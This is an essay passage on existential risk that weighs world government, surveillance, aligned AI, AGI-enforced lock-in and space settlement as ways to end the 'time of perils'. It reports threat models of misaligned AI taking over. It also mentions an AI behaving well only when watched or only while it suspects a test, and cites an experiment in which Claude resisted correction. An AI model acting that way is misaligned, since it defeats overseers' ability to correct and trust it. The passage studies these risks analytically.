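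A world authority could still reduce the total risk, even if it might become a permanent tyranny. Suppose that the chance of other existential catastrophes is 30 per cent without a world authority and 10 per cent with one. The authority then improves humanity's prospects as long as its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny is below about 22 per cent. If both chances of catastrophe were a tenth as large, the limit would be about 2 per cent. People who think the present is very dangerous therefore have much more reason to accept a world authority than people who do not.

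But the risk of tyranny would also have to fall with time. If the authority had a 1 per cent chance per century of falling permanently into the wrong hands, humanity would have replaced one state risk with another. Tyrants also might not be good at preventing other disasters. According to Bayesian Investor, the chapter on totalitarianism claims that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters, though in some ways better equipped to handle the ones they take seriously.

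### Liberty and the right to decide

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* goes further in defending liberty. States caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold of devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A government responsible for preventing every catastrophe would first have to stay in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent and to block harmless inventions that might create rivals. It would also want dangerous technologies for itself, such as nuclear weapons and an AI that watches everyone.

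The essay also argues that free research makes people safer. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, drawing many balls from Bostrom's urn at once makes the antidote more likely to arrive in time. This is correct, but the effect may be small. Suppose 100 inventions appear in random order, and one is deadly and another is its antidote. The antidote has a 50 per cent chance of coming before the deadly invention if they appear one at a time, and about a 55 per cent chance of coming before or with it if they appear in batches of ten. Faster research would help more if people could survive for a while without the antidote, because they would get it sooner.

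Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by emigrating. Emigration now protects those who leave and puts some pressure on governments to treat people well. Bostrom's two changes would weaken this protection even without a formal world government, because every country would have to watch its citizens.

Cremer and Kemp ask who has the right to make such a choice. Some people would welcome the surveillance Bostrom describes while others would be appalled, and the scholars who study existential risk are a small and unrepresentative group. They doubt that questions of value can wait for Ord's Long Reflection, because people cannot protect themselves from dystopia without deciding what counts as one. Cremer and Kemp want the public to deliberate on which risks are worth taking.

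Cremer and Kemp also fear what they call the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by reasserting their authority with emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and fear of sudden nuclear war led it to let the President alone order a nuclear attack. These examples suggest that emergency measures can outlast the emergency. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. Those powers may not have caused the extra deaths, since governments that were already coping badly may have used more emergency powers.

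Democratic deliberation would not fully settle the matter. A country might vote to protect its citizens' privacy, but Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even one state to leave a gap that could let someone release a germ that killed billions. A worldwide majority might also approve a system that later generations could not abolish.

### Bostrom's reservations

A reader of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* fairly objected that it makes Bostrom sound more enthusiastic about surveillance and world government than he is. He says that surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government could become a single point of failure, and its officials might be remote and hard to control. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. His argument supports only narrow powers to stop acts that nearly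 everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation.

One compromise would be to build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this could create "turnkey totalitarianism", because a future tyrant who gained control of the system could simply turn it on. He replies that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a much worse system from being built during a crisis. He also suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates and officials see only the information they need.

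Such safeguards would make the system less reliable. Suppose five independent guardians must all agree before the police can act, and each has a one in ten chance of being corrupt. The chance that all five are corrupt is only one in 100,000. But if each honest guardian wrongly refuses one request in 100, the police will fail to act on about 5 per cent of genuine alarms. If only three guardians must agree, the police will fail to act on only about one genuine alarm in 100,000, but the chance that at least three guardians are corrupt rises to nearly 1 per cent. If thousands of people tried to use a weapon that could end civilisation, even one failure in 100,000 could be too many.

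### Many centres of power

The main alternative is to leave power divided and make attacks less harmful, as Shulman's measures against disease would do. Nielsen calls for "coceleration", or speeding up safety along with technology. He expects the market will not supply some kinds of safety and may work against them, so governments or charities would have to pay for them. But many independent bodies could do this without any of them needing to control the rest.

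Dividing the world into independent countries is excellent protection against permanent global tyranny, as long as no country can conquer the others, because every country would have to become a tyranny. It is very bad protection against a weapon that would destroy everyone, because only one country would have to release it. If each of ten independent countries has a one in ten chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion. If each has a one in 100 chance of releasing such a weapon, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10 per cent, and with 200 countries it would be about 87 per cent.

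Defensive technology helps by making the second kind of danger more like the first. If each country can keep a germ out, one country's mistake no longer kills everyone. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* suggests that people could survive even if nuclear bombs were easy to make, by constructing stronger buildings or living far apart. That seems optimistic, since it might mean giving up cities, but humanity could probably survive without them.

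The worst cases are the recipes for ruin that Nielsen calls "dominant", meaning that other technology would be little help against them. His hypothetical example is a cheap way to make a black hole. He thinks the only protection against that one would probably be to suppress the branches of science that led to it. Decentralised defence could not do this, because a single country that continued the research could still produce the recipe. Nobody knows whether any dominant recipe exists. If none does, divided power and good defences look much safer than a world authority.

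A middle course might be to divide power in general but give a world body control over only the few technologies that nobody can defend against. This body would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency with real powers of enforcement, and it would tempt a tyrant less than a full world government. But it would have to tell its inspectors what to look for, which would teach each of them something about how to destroy the world. Bostrom describes a similar problem faced by Leo Szilard, the physicist who tried to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions. Szilard could not easily convince them without explaining the danger, which spread the idea further.

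## Would a settled understanding of intelligence end the danger?

Treaties, inspectors and world governments all depend on people continuing to make the decisions. Most inventions, including the atomic bomb, give the existing decision-makers something new to use, but an AI more capable than people could replace them. The future of even a rich, peaceful and well-governed society would then depend on what that AI was trying to achieve.

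Such minds would also reopen the question of whether dangerous inventions remain. Scientists might one day stop making important discoveries only because they had reached the limits of the human brain, and a more capable mind could then make more. A society could therefore be safe in every other respect and still have its most dangerous transition ahead of it. It could refuse to build such minds, but it would have to stop everyone else from building them for as long as the society lasted, which would replace a transition risk with a state risk.

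### What people would have to understand

People would need to know how capable minds come to have goals. Human goals shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest that evolution produced this instability. People have a collection of rough goals that tended to lead to many descendants, rather than a deliberate aim of having as many as possible, and the most useful goals varied with a person's age and circumstances. Developers who understood how training gives an AI its goals might be able to remove these causes of instability.

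People who understood intelligence would also need to know how to build minds that keep the goals their makers intended. An AI must learn in order to stay useful, and learning might change its goals. This would matter less if designers could keep the goal in a separate part of the system, such as a formula for scoring outcomes. In humans, however, values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. If AI is similar, nobody could be sure that new experiences wouldn't change its values.

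The meaning of a goal may change even if its wording stays the same. Suppose designers tell an AI to protect democracy, and people later create digital minds that can copy themselves. If every copy has a vote, whoever makes the most copies will win elections. The AI would have to decide whether this was still democracy, and its original instructions might not cover the case.

The hardest part may be becoming confident that no further surprise of the same size remains. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his periodic table for undiscovered elements, several of which chemists later found, but he did not anticipate argon, neon and their relatives, which needed a new column. A theory of minds could be just as successful and still omit a kind of mind that nobody had thought of building. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), think humanity is still very far from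 scientific and philosophical maturity, with consciousness, ethics and the theory of rational choice among the subjects people do not fully understand.

As of October 2026, nobody has a settled understanding of intelligence. A team at OpenAI has worked out in detail how a small part of one neural network operates. Finnveden and colleagues put the team's pace very roughly at 50,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, in 50 days. A network with a trillion parameters would take almost three million years at that pace, so Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to do most of the analysis. Watching how a system behaves is a poor substitute for understanding how it works. van der Merwe and Stafforini, who write a newsletter on existential risk, summarise four reasons from the writer Holden Karnofsky. An AI may only appear to behave well, it may behave differently once it has power over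 people, current systems may lack the abilities that most need study, and far more capable systems may be too alien to prepare for. The third reason has lost some force as models have improved, since Claude resisted correction in an experiment that Growiec and Prettner cite. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, many of them researchers and public figures, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence would be safe, and there is still no such agreement.

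### The argument from aligned AI

Many people who work on AI risk expect aligned AI to end the time of perils. David Bernard examined their argument in a 2023 analysis for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They argue that existential risk is high now, mostly because somebody may build a powerful AI with the wrong goals. An aligned AI would protect people from the other dangers and help civilisation spread beyond the Earth. The future would then be so long and so good that reducing existential risk today is worth more than anything else people could do.

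Bernard divides the argument into four main claims and 18 premises:

| Main claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it | 1. People will be able to build and afford AI that plans and understands its strategic position. 2. They will have strong incentives to use it. 3. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. 4. People will deploy some misaligned AI that seeks power. 5. Some of it will permanently disempower humanity. 6. Other risks are substantial but will not destroy humanity first. |
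| Aligned AI will make the risk very low and keep it low | 7. It can solve the other existential risks. 8. It will eliminate the risk from misaligned AI. 9. It will stay aligned indefinitely. 10. No bad actor will ever control it. 11. There are no unknown dangers. |
| The future will be long, large and good | 12. Aligned AI will produce a great deal of value. 13. The lives of humans and their descendants will be good. 14. Animals' lives will not be too bad. 15. Digital minds matter morally, and their lives will not be too bad. 16. Humanity will not meet aliens. |
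| Securing this future matters overwhelmingly | 17. The value of a world is the sum of the values within it. 18. Future lives do not count for much less as time goes on. |

Premises 7 to 11 are the most relevant to whether the danger would end. Bernard doubts that even a very capable AI could prevent supervolcanic eruptions or gamma-ray bursts, but people do not need to prevent a disaster if they can survive it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that eruptions and asteroid impacts threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years. A civilisation run by AI could get through this on nuclear power or stored energy. Keeping people alive would be harder because they would also need food.

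War between great powers may be a harder problem, and AI could make it worse by speeding up arms races. Biological weapons are safe to leave in the world only if defence has the advantage or if AI can stop people from using them, which might require more surveillance than people would accept. Rethink Priorities adds that developers might have to limit what an AI can do to keep it aligned. An AI that people could trust might then be too weak to protect them.

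Premise 8 requires an aligned AI to stop anyone from building a dangerous one later. It could probably do this if it were already much more powerful than any rival, but people might have to give up some freedom. Premise 9 is more demanding because it has no time limit. If the AI had even a small constant chance of permanently losing its intended goals, the protection would eventually end.

Premise 10 is necessary because an AI can be aligned with the wrong people, and could then faithfully serve a dictator or a terrorist group. Bernard also counts people who would never use AI to settle other stars as potentially harmful. They might leave the future much smaller than it could have been, but they would not endanger anyone already alive by doing so.

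In replies to readers of *Charting the precipice*, the forum version of his analysis, Bernard said he was least sure of the claims about AI lowering other risks and staying aligned, and that premise 11 seemed the least plausible of all. Premise 11 is also stronger than it needs to be, because a civilisation can be secure while some dangers remain unknown if they are rare enough or it can respond to them in time.

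### Do 18 uncertain premises make the argument improbable?

Rethink Priorities concludes that a low credence in this version of the argument is reasonable. Anyone who relied on it alone would have to base their decisions on a probability below 1 per cent. To illustrate how the probability could be that low, a footnote assumes that the argument needs all 18 premises and that they are independent. If each premise has a 75 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.56 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about one in 262,000. At 25 per cent each, it is about one in 69 billion, but the footnote's figure for this case is 100 times too high because of an arithmetical slip.

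Bernard calls these numbers illustrative and admits that some of the premises may not be necessary. In reply to readers, he said that the argument needs only the four main claims and agreed that it would still work if AI were the only existential risk. If the four claims are independent and each has a 75 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 32 per cent, compared with 0.56 per cent for 18 such premises. A broad claim shouldn't be given the same probability as each of its parts, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on how the argument is divided.

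Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this danger the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100 per cent, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of an American presidential nomination in which a prediction market gave one candidate about a 75 per cent chance. That might have meant an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention. Either figure might have looked overconfident by itself. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a blog post by someone whose calculation Yudkowsky had criticised, quotes his warning that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

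Multiplying probabilities is valid if the argument needs every step and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Treating related premises as independent can greatly change the result. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that people will develop a good science of alignment. If they do, premises 7 to 11 each have a 95 per cent chance of being true, and if they do not, each has only a 25 per cent chance. Each premise then has a 60 per cent chance overall. Multiplying five chances of 60 per cent gives about 8 per cent, but the actual chance that all five are true is about 39 per cent.

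Some of the premises should be left out of the product when estimating the chance that the danger will pass. Whether animals will have good lives and whether value adds up across lives affect how much the future is worth, but not whether civilisation will be safe. If premise 3 is false and aligned AI turns out to be easy to build, safety becomes more likely. Bernard notes that language models interpret vague instructions sensibly, which is some evidence that it will be easy. Civilisation may also become safe in ways that do not depend on AI, such as through the defences against disease that Shulman describes.

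The number of premises is therefore little reason to think that safety is improbable. But rejecting the multiplication of their probabilities does not make the five premises about aligned AI likely to be true. Two of them require an arrangement to last indefinitely, and the argument needs a mechanism that would make it last.

### How AI could keep an institution stable

Finnveden and colleagues assume the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that an institution run by AGI could keep the same purpose for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim this is feasible but don't predict that anyone will do it.

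The institution would begin by recording its purpose in great detail. With AGI, the founders could spend years discussing difficult cases with an artificial mind and then store the whole mind. Whenever a new problem arose, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask for its judgement. If people learned to reproduce human brains on computers, they could store the founders' own minds too. Readers of the Bible, by contrast, have a text that leaves much unsaid, and they cannot ask its writers what they would have thought about a modern technology.

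The institution would also have to protect these records from damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go by the majority. If each copy of a particular digit has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in 10,000, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way. The extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so protecting a trillion operations takes about twice as much as protecting a million. The copies must fail independently, as with Eubanks's hard drives, so the institution would have to spread them around the world.

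None of this prevents a mind from changing because of what it learns. The institution could limit such drift by resetting its AI workers to an earlier state after each task. Supervisors who had learned less about a project, and so had less opportunity to change, could veto anything dangerous. For a major decision, the institution could give several fresh copies of the original mind the same arguments in different orders and see whether they agreed. It could also test its workers in simulated emergencies and examine their internal workings to see whether they behaved well only because they suspected a test.

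If some argument still caused disagreement that couldn't be resolved, the institution could forbid anyone to think about it. It could even stop all philosophical and technological progress. This might preserve its values, but if it stopped progress too early, it might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

An institution like this would face an easier alignment problem than companies competing to build superintelligence. Its AI systems would not have to be smarter than people, and they could be slow and expensive because the institution could ban faster rivals. Their values would only have to be close to the founders'. Finnveden and colleagues think this problem is probably solvable with enough time and effort, but people might not solve it before misaligned AI takes over.

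The institution could then use its loyal systems to watch everyone else. In 2022, computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, so a digital guard for one person would have cost about $88,000 a year, several times the world's average output per person. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and a hundredfold fall would cut the guard's cost to below $900 a year. The institution might need much less surveillance, perhaps only enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unoccupied regions of space.

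Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more confident about storing goals and defeating opponents than about preventing drift. They know of no specific, credible objection to complete stability but cannot rule out every source of change. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up all further progress if necessary. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. Their case for copying goals is strong, but no one has tested whether a mind can run a changing world for centuries and keep its goals.

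### A bad order could last just as long

Such an institution could serve good or bad purposes. The same stored minds and supervisors could preserve democracy, enforce a ban on terrible weapons, compel people to honour one religion or carry out the wishes of one small group. If the purpose were bad enough, the institution's stability would make it an existential catastrophe.

Dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may desert them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that loyal AI soldiers and officials would remove this weakness, which has helped bring down past tyrannies. AI also need not age or die, but this would probably matter much less than a loyal army of machines. Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years.

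An institution could also preserve values that made no sense by preventing anyone from examining them. Its values might become permanent gradually, without any initial plan to make them last forever. For example, a government might first try to secure itself for a few decades, then use better technology to extend this to centuries. Two rivals could even build machines to enforce a treaty indefinitely and be unable to undo it after both regretted it.

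All of this assumes that somebody first becomes dominant. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting dominance. Without such an advantage or an agreement to create a common institution, several powers might each preserve their own values, and war between them would remain possible.

Avoiding stability altogether would not be safe either, because a world that could always change could eventually fall under a permanent tyranny. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that its founders approved, such as voting or moral reflection. This seems the most attractive option, but it would need great care, because the institution would have to decide who could vote and what counted as honest reflection, and a tyrant might gain power through the same approved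 processes as a reformer.

### What people cannot leave to superintelligence

Even if aligned superintelligence could do all this, MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think it would be best to work only on alignment and leave everything else until later. They do accept that some problems can wait. For example, searching for new drugs by hand today will make little difference once AI can search much faster. They also expect advanced nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences to arrive late enough that most preparation now would have limited value.

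Other problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. People might use moderately capable AI to seize a country or a company, and a later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power if those people controlled it. This danger may well come before a takeover by AI itself, because an AI could take over more easily with help from people who already had some power. Highly destructive weapons might also appear before good defences, and AI might damage public debate before anyone could use AI to improve it.

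The best opportunity to solve a problem may come well before the problem itself. The United States and China do not yet know which of them, if either, will lead in superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, so both could gain by agreeing in advance to share. Once one of them had won, it would have no such reason to agree. They would still need a way to make the agreement binding, since the winner would be tempted to break it.

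Institutions may also move too slowly, and superintelligence might not do much to speed up treaty negotiations or shorten politicians' terms of office. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the history of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Arkhipov would have less than an hour to persuade his captain not to fire. AI advisers could help people think faster, but only if people listened to them.

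It also matters who gets this advice and what kind of advice it is. A superintelligent adviser might flatter a president or help him stay in power, or it might refuse and question his assumptions. If only a few people had access to the best advisers, others would find it hard to hold those few to account. Superintelligence could therefore be aligned with its users and still leave the world in greater danger.

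### The most dangerous stage

Cotton-Barratt (2024) thinks the existential danger from AI is probably greatest partway through its development, when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman, though he is not very confident about this. His paper, *AI safety tax dynamics*, considers how the "safety tax" changes from stage to stage, meaning how much people need to invest in safety relative to what they invest in making AI more capable.

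AI that was only about as good as people at research and planning would have few ways to destroy humanity. It would struggle to build an independent base of power or to run a leading laboratory in secret, since this would take enormous computing resources. It might try to influence a company from within, but the company would have more power and could look for signs of interference. This last point assumes that companies do look and understand what they find.

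Cotton-Barratt expects AI safety to require fewer resources again once AI is extremely capable. He thinks there must be some way to structure a mind so that it does useful and safe thinking, and by then researchers would have much more practice in looking for it, as well as help from earlier AI systems. Everyone might also understand the danger well enough to agree on demanding precautions. A completely new kind of AI could make some of this experience obsolete, but he thinks general lessons about how to do the work would probably still apply.

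On the way to a settled understanding of intelligence, AI might automate some fields of research long before others. Researchers can easily measure whether a system has become faster or scores better on a test, but not so easily whether it has become safer. AI may therefore learn to improve capabilities before it can do comparable work on safety. Suppose developers need to spend 10 per cent of their effort on safety when AI is at the human level, 60 per cent when it is moderately superhuman and 10 per cent when it is mature. If competition prevents them from spending more than 30 per cent, they will be safe in the first and last stages but not while AI is moderately superhuman.

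Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that uneven progress could also put safety research ahead. His argument is about AI that people fail to align. If the more serious threat is people using obedient AI to seize power, the worst period could come earlier, when AI is useful to them but not yet powerful enough to act alone.

The claim that safety becomes easier later depends on AI reasoning well about questions that people cannot settle by experiment. Will Aldred, who replied to the post, thought that unless developers made a special effort, a superintelligence aligned with their intentions would have only a 30 to 40 per cent chance of not causing an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. It seemed to him that AI improves most in subjects with clear right answers, such as mathematics, and philosophy has few such answers.

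Cotton-Barratt replied that he was relying on a weaker ability. An AI would need to predict, for example, whether well-informed people would consider a new system's actions terrible. This question has a factual answer even if nobody can safely test it, and developers could train the skill on easier cases with known answers. He expects AI to have some of this ability by the time it approaches strong superintelligence, and he thinks that would be enough to build more powerful systems that do what people intend. He does not claim it would be enough to build an AI that people could safely put in charge of the world.

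## Would settling other worlds end the danger?

While everyone lives on one planet, a single mistake by an AI, a government or a laboratory could affect them all. Self-sufficient settlements on other worlds might remove that weakness. Sagan wrote that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring" to stay alive. Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that Elon Musk has given much the same reason for settling Mars. The astronomer Milan Cirkovic (2018) defends the idea in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, arguing that the Earth's biosphere is a single system and that one system is always more fragile than many.

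### The arithmetic of backups

How much settling other worlds would reduce the danger depends on which risks the settlements share. Suppose that humanity has three settlements and that each faces an independent 1 per cent risk of destruction per century. The chance of losing all three in the same century is one in a million. If there is also a 0.5 per cent risk per century of a disaster that would destroy all of them together, the total risk is 0.5001 per cent. With ten settlements, the chance of losing them all to separate disasters in one century would fall to one in 10^20, but the total risk would still be about 0.5 per cent.

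The figure of one in a million also holds only if survivors quickly resettle any world that dies. If they do, and there is no shared danger, humanity would last about 100 million years on average. If they can't, the settlements would die one by one, and the last would survive for only about 18,000 years on average, compared with 10,000 for a single settlement.

*The real issues with colonizing space* (2019), a blog post, points out that any colony in the near future would probably need many vital supplies from Earth, so it would not long outlast civilisation there. If it ran out of spare parts a few years after Earth's factories closed, it would not serve as a backup for humanity.

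For a long time to come, the best refuge from a disaster on Earth may be a shelter on Earth. Jordan Stone (2025) observes in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that almost no disaster confined to one planet would leave Earth less habitable than Mars. Even after a large asteroid impact, survivors would have air to breathe. Cirkovic accepts that refuges, food stores and DNA banks on Earth could help humanity survive longer, though he thinks people could provide many of these more efficiently in space.

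Some critics also ask whom a refuge in space would be for. Cirkovic answers in *We the Living* that, biologically, there is only one humanity to save. That is a fair answer if the aim is to prevent extinction, but the survival of a few thousand people on Mars would do little for the eight billion on Earth.

### Which dangers would the settlements share?

Ord's estimates suggest that settlements on other worlds would share most of the danger. He puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. If settlements removed every natural risk, that total would fall only from 16.67 per cent to 16.66 per cent. They might also help humanity survive nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, which would lower the total to about 16.4 per cent. Even if they also removed the whole risk from engineered pandemics, about 13.5 per cent would remain, mostly from AI.

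Thorstad doubts that settlements in the solar system would do much to reduce the danger from pandemics or AI. He thinks that people able to design a disease that killed everyone on Earth could probably get it to other planets too. He also finds it hard to believe that a machine able to take control of all life on Earth would be unable to deal with a few colonists on Mars.

He is probably right about the machine, but his case is weaker for disease. With today's rockets, the journey to Mars usually takes more than six months, which is long enough for most infections to become obvious. The settlers would also already be living behind airlocks and air filters. An attacker would have to smuggle the germ in or design one that stayed hidden for a very long time.

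### How much would distance help?

The distances between stars might give better protection. Thorstad credits Cirkovic with the point that a civilisation spread over many light years may have years to prepare for a catastrophe that starts in one of its systems, if nothing can travel faster than light.

The amount of warning depends on how fast the danger travels. The nearest star is about 4.2 light years away, so a hostile fleet leaving the Sun at half the speed of light would take 8.4 years to get there. People at the other end could see it leave after 4.2 years, which would give them another 4.2 years to prepare. If the fleet travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light, they would have about two weeks. A harmful message would travel at the speed of light, so it would arrive with no warning.

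Thorstad's main objection is that people will not have spread over many stars for thousands of years, but humanity is unlikely to survive the time of perils unless it is short. The first ships could leave sooner: Stone reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, for the first crewed interstellar mission is 2248. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, a ship that left then would reach the nearest star in about 2670. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 31 per cent chance of surviving until that date. If it took 5,000 years to build a civilisation spread widely enough to be safe, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in 9,000.

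Something else would therefore have to reduce the risk first. Settlement could still help keep it low afterwards by protecting humanity against natural hazards.

Matthew Rendall (2024) replies to Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that with enough settlements, humanity could survive even if most of them did not. If a hostile superintelligence tried to trick other worlds into listening to its messages, some might block all outside communication, perhaps with the help of their own superintelligence. Others might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and survive for a long time in simpler conditions.

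If 1,000 worlds each had an independent 1 per cent chance of cutting themselves off successfully, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99.99 per cent, which supports Rendall's argument. But the chances might not be independent, because an attacker that learned to defeat one world's defences might then be able to defeat them all. And people without modern technology could survive only where the air is breathable, which rules out every other planet in the solar system.

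### Would the worlds fight each other?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space increases existential risk, partly by making military conflict more likely. As Stone remembers his argument, a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be the point of no return, because its culture would diverge from Earth's and nobody on Earth could control what it did. This is a serious problem for the backup argument, because a colony must be self-sufficient to be a useful backup.

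Deudney's work inspired the philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, who makes a similar case in Nautilus' *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* and in a longer 2018 journal article. Torres expects settlers on different planets to evolve into different species, as animals do on islands, and to develop their own religions and political systems. With no common ruler to keep the peace, these groups would live in constant fear of each other, much as Thomas Hobbes thought people would without a government. They might also have far more powerful weapons than ours. *Thomas Hobbes in space* (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion that, when it comes to colonising space, "the longer the delay, the better".

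Cirkovic replies that Torres treats very different distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system but would take years or decades to reach nearby stars. Ancient empires coped with long delays, and people may live much longer in future. Distance would have some of the effects Torres describes only across the whole galaxy, where messages would take thousands of years. Cirkovic also expects people to become far more diverse even if they stay on Earth, where hostile groups could attack each other much more easily. He argues that if diversity leads to war, Torres's reasoning would also justify suppressing diversity on Earth.

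Cirkovic thinks that interstellar wars would rarely be worth fighting. Attackers would have to send their forces across light years, while defenders would have theirs close at hand and could destroy their resources rather than surrender them. Anyone who wanted raw materials could get them from billions of undefended stars. This is a good argument against wars for plunder, but it doesn't address wars that start from fear, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike". Cirkovic expects aggression to fade once natural selection no longer shapes our descendants, but they could still fear an attack without having aggressive instincts.

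Fear would be less of a problem if attacks were unlikely to succeed. In a comment on Stone's post, Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, notes that destroying something very distant requires concentrating a great deal of energy on a very small target. Defenders could spoil the attacker's aim by moving unpredictably. He says this is only one argument, but he thinks defence would more likely than not have the advantage.

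Torres also imagined weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Cirkovic calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars away from one another would take tens or hundreds of millions of years and as much energy as converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy. But an attacker could kill everyone in a galaxy without moving its stars.

### Dangers that could spread between stars

Stone looks for disasters that could destroy a civilisation however far it had spread. One could come from machines that travel to other stars, build copies of themselves from the materials there and send the copies on to more stars. If every machine built two others, there would be more than 100 billion after 37 rounds of copying, enough for every star in a galaxy of 100 billion. Someone could program them to attack any world that showed signs of technology.

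Another possibility is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough event might create a bubble of more stable space. The bubble would grow at the speed of light and tear apart all the matter it reached. Nobody could see it coming, because no light could arrive before it did. Strange matter, which Bostrom uses in his example of a physics accident, might also spread from star to star.

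Stone guesses that there is a 50 per cent chance that vacuum decay is possible and a 20 per cent chance that strange matter is a real danger, and suspects that people have yet to think of more than half of such threats. Finnveden points out that the 50 per cent comes from a survey about whether vacuum decay is possible in principle, and that respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could cause it.

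Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden's argument seems stronger. Physicists can predict how a black hole of 10^100 kilograms would behave, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter. Finnveden also expects an advanced civilisation to notice self-copying machines and destroy them before they become too numerous.

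If any of these dangers is real, each new settlement is another place where it could start. Ord illustrates this in a comment on Stone's post with a model in which each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation everywhere. Survivors can resettle a lost planet unless every planet is lost in the same century.

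| Number of planets | Chance of losing them all separately | Chance that one destroys them all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.0004% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 100 | effectively zero | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | effectively zero | 63% | 63% |

In Ord's model, the risk is lowest with six planets, which would give humanity a half-life of about ten million years. A civilisation with 100 planets would be in about as much danger as one with four. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, so six is not a recommendation, but the model shows how settlement can make humanity safer at first and then more dangerous to itself.

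Without the shared danger, humanity would need surprisingly few planets to have a chance of lasting forever. Two by the tenth century, four by the hundredth and six by the thousandth would be enough, if it kept adding two each time its age grew tenfold, because the hazard in century n would then fall as 1/n². But the shared danger in Ord's model never falls below one in a million per century, so, as with Eubanks's hard drives, all the planets would eventually be lost.

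The more star systems a civilisation settled, the more careful each would have to be. To keep the shared risk at 1 per cent per century across 100 billion systems, each would have to limit its own contribution to about one in ten trillion per century. Ord thinks humanity might reduce the risk to 1 per cent per century within a few centuries, but he is much less sure that it could meet the stricter standard. Good relations between the systems would not be enough, because any one of them could cause the disaster by accident. Adding people to a well-governed system may be less dangerous than adding another system, because a government can restrain its most careless citizens.

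Settlements could not move out of reach of each other's disasters by speed alone. If two ships left Earth in opposite directions at 70 per cent of the speed of light, each would see the other receding at 94 per cent of it, so a disaster moving at the speed of light could still catch them. The expansion of the universe will eventually separate distant regions for good, but Jelle Donders, a reader of Stone's post, estimated that our local group of galaxies will be cut off in 100 to 150 billion years.

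### Keeping every settlement safe

Ord suggests that humanity might bind all its settlements to a common constitution, which could forbid them to attack each other or prepare advanced weapons. It could also make most settlements incapable of destroying the others. Some might contain only energy-gathering machines, some might have people living happily with simple technology, and others might have people in virtual worlds who could not affect anything outside.

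Stone considers a stronger authority that would travel with the settlers or ahead of them. Nobody could overthrow it, and it would know every possible route to disaster and be able to block each one. Stone admits that this sounds authoritarian and comes close to describing God.

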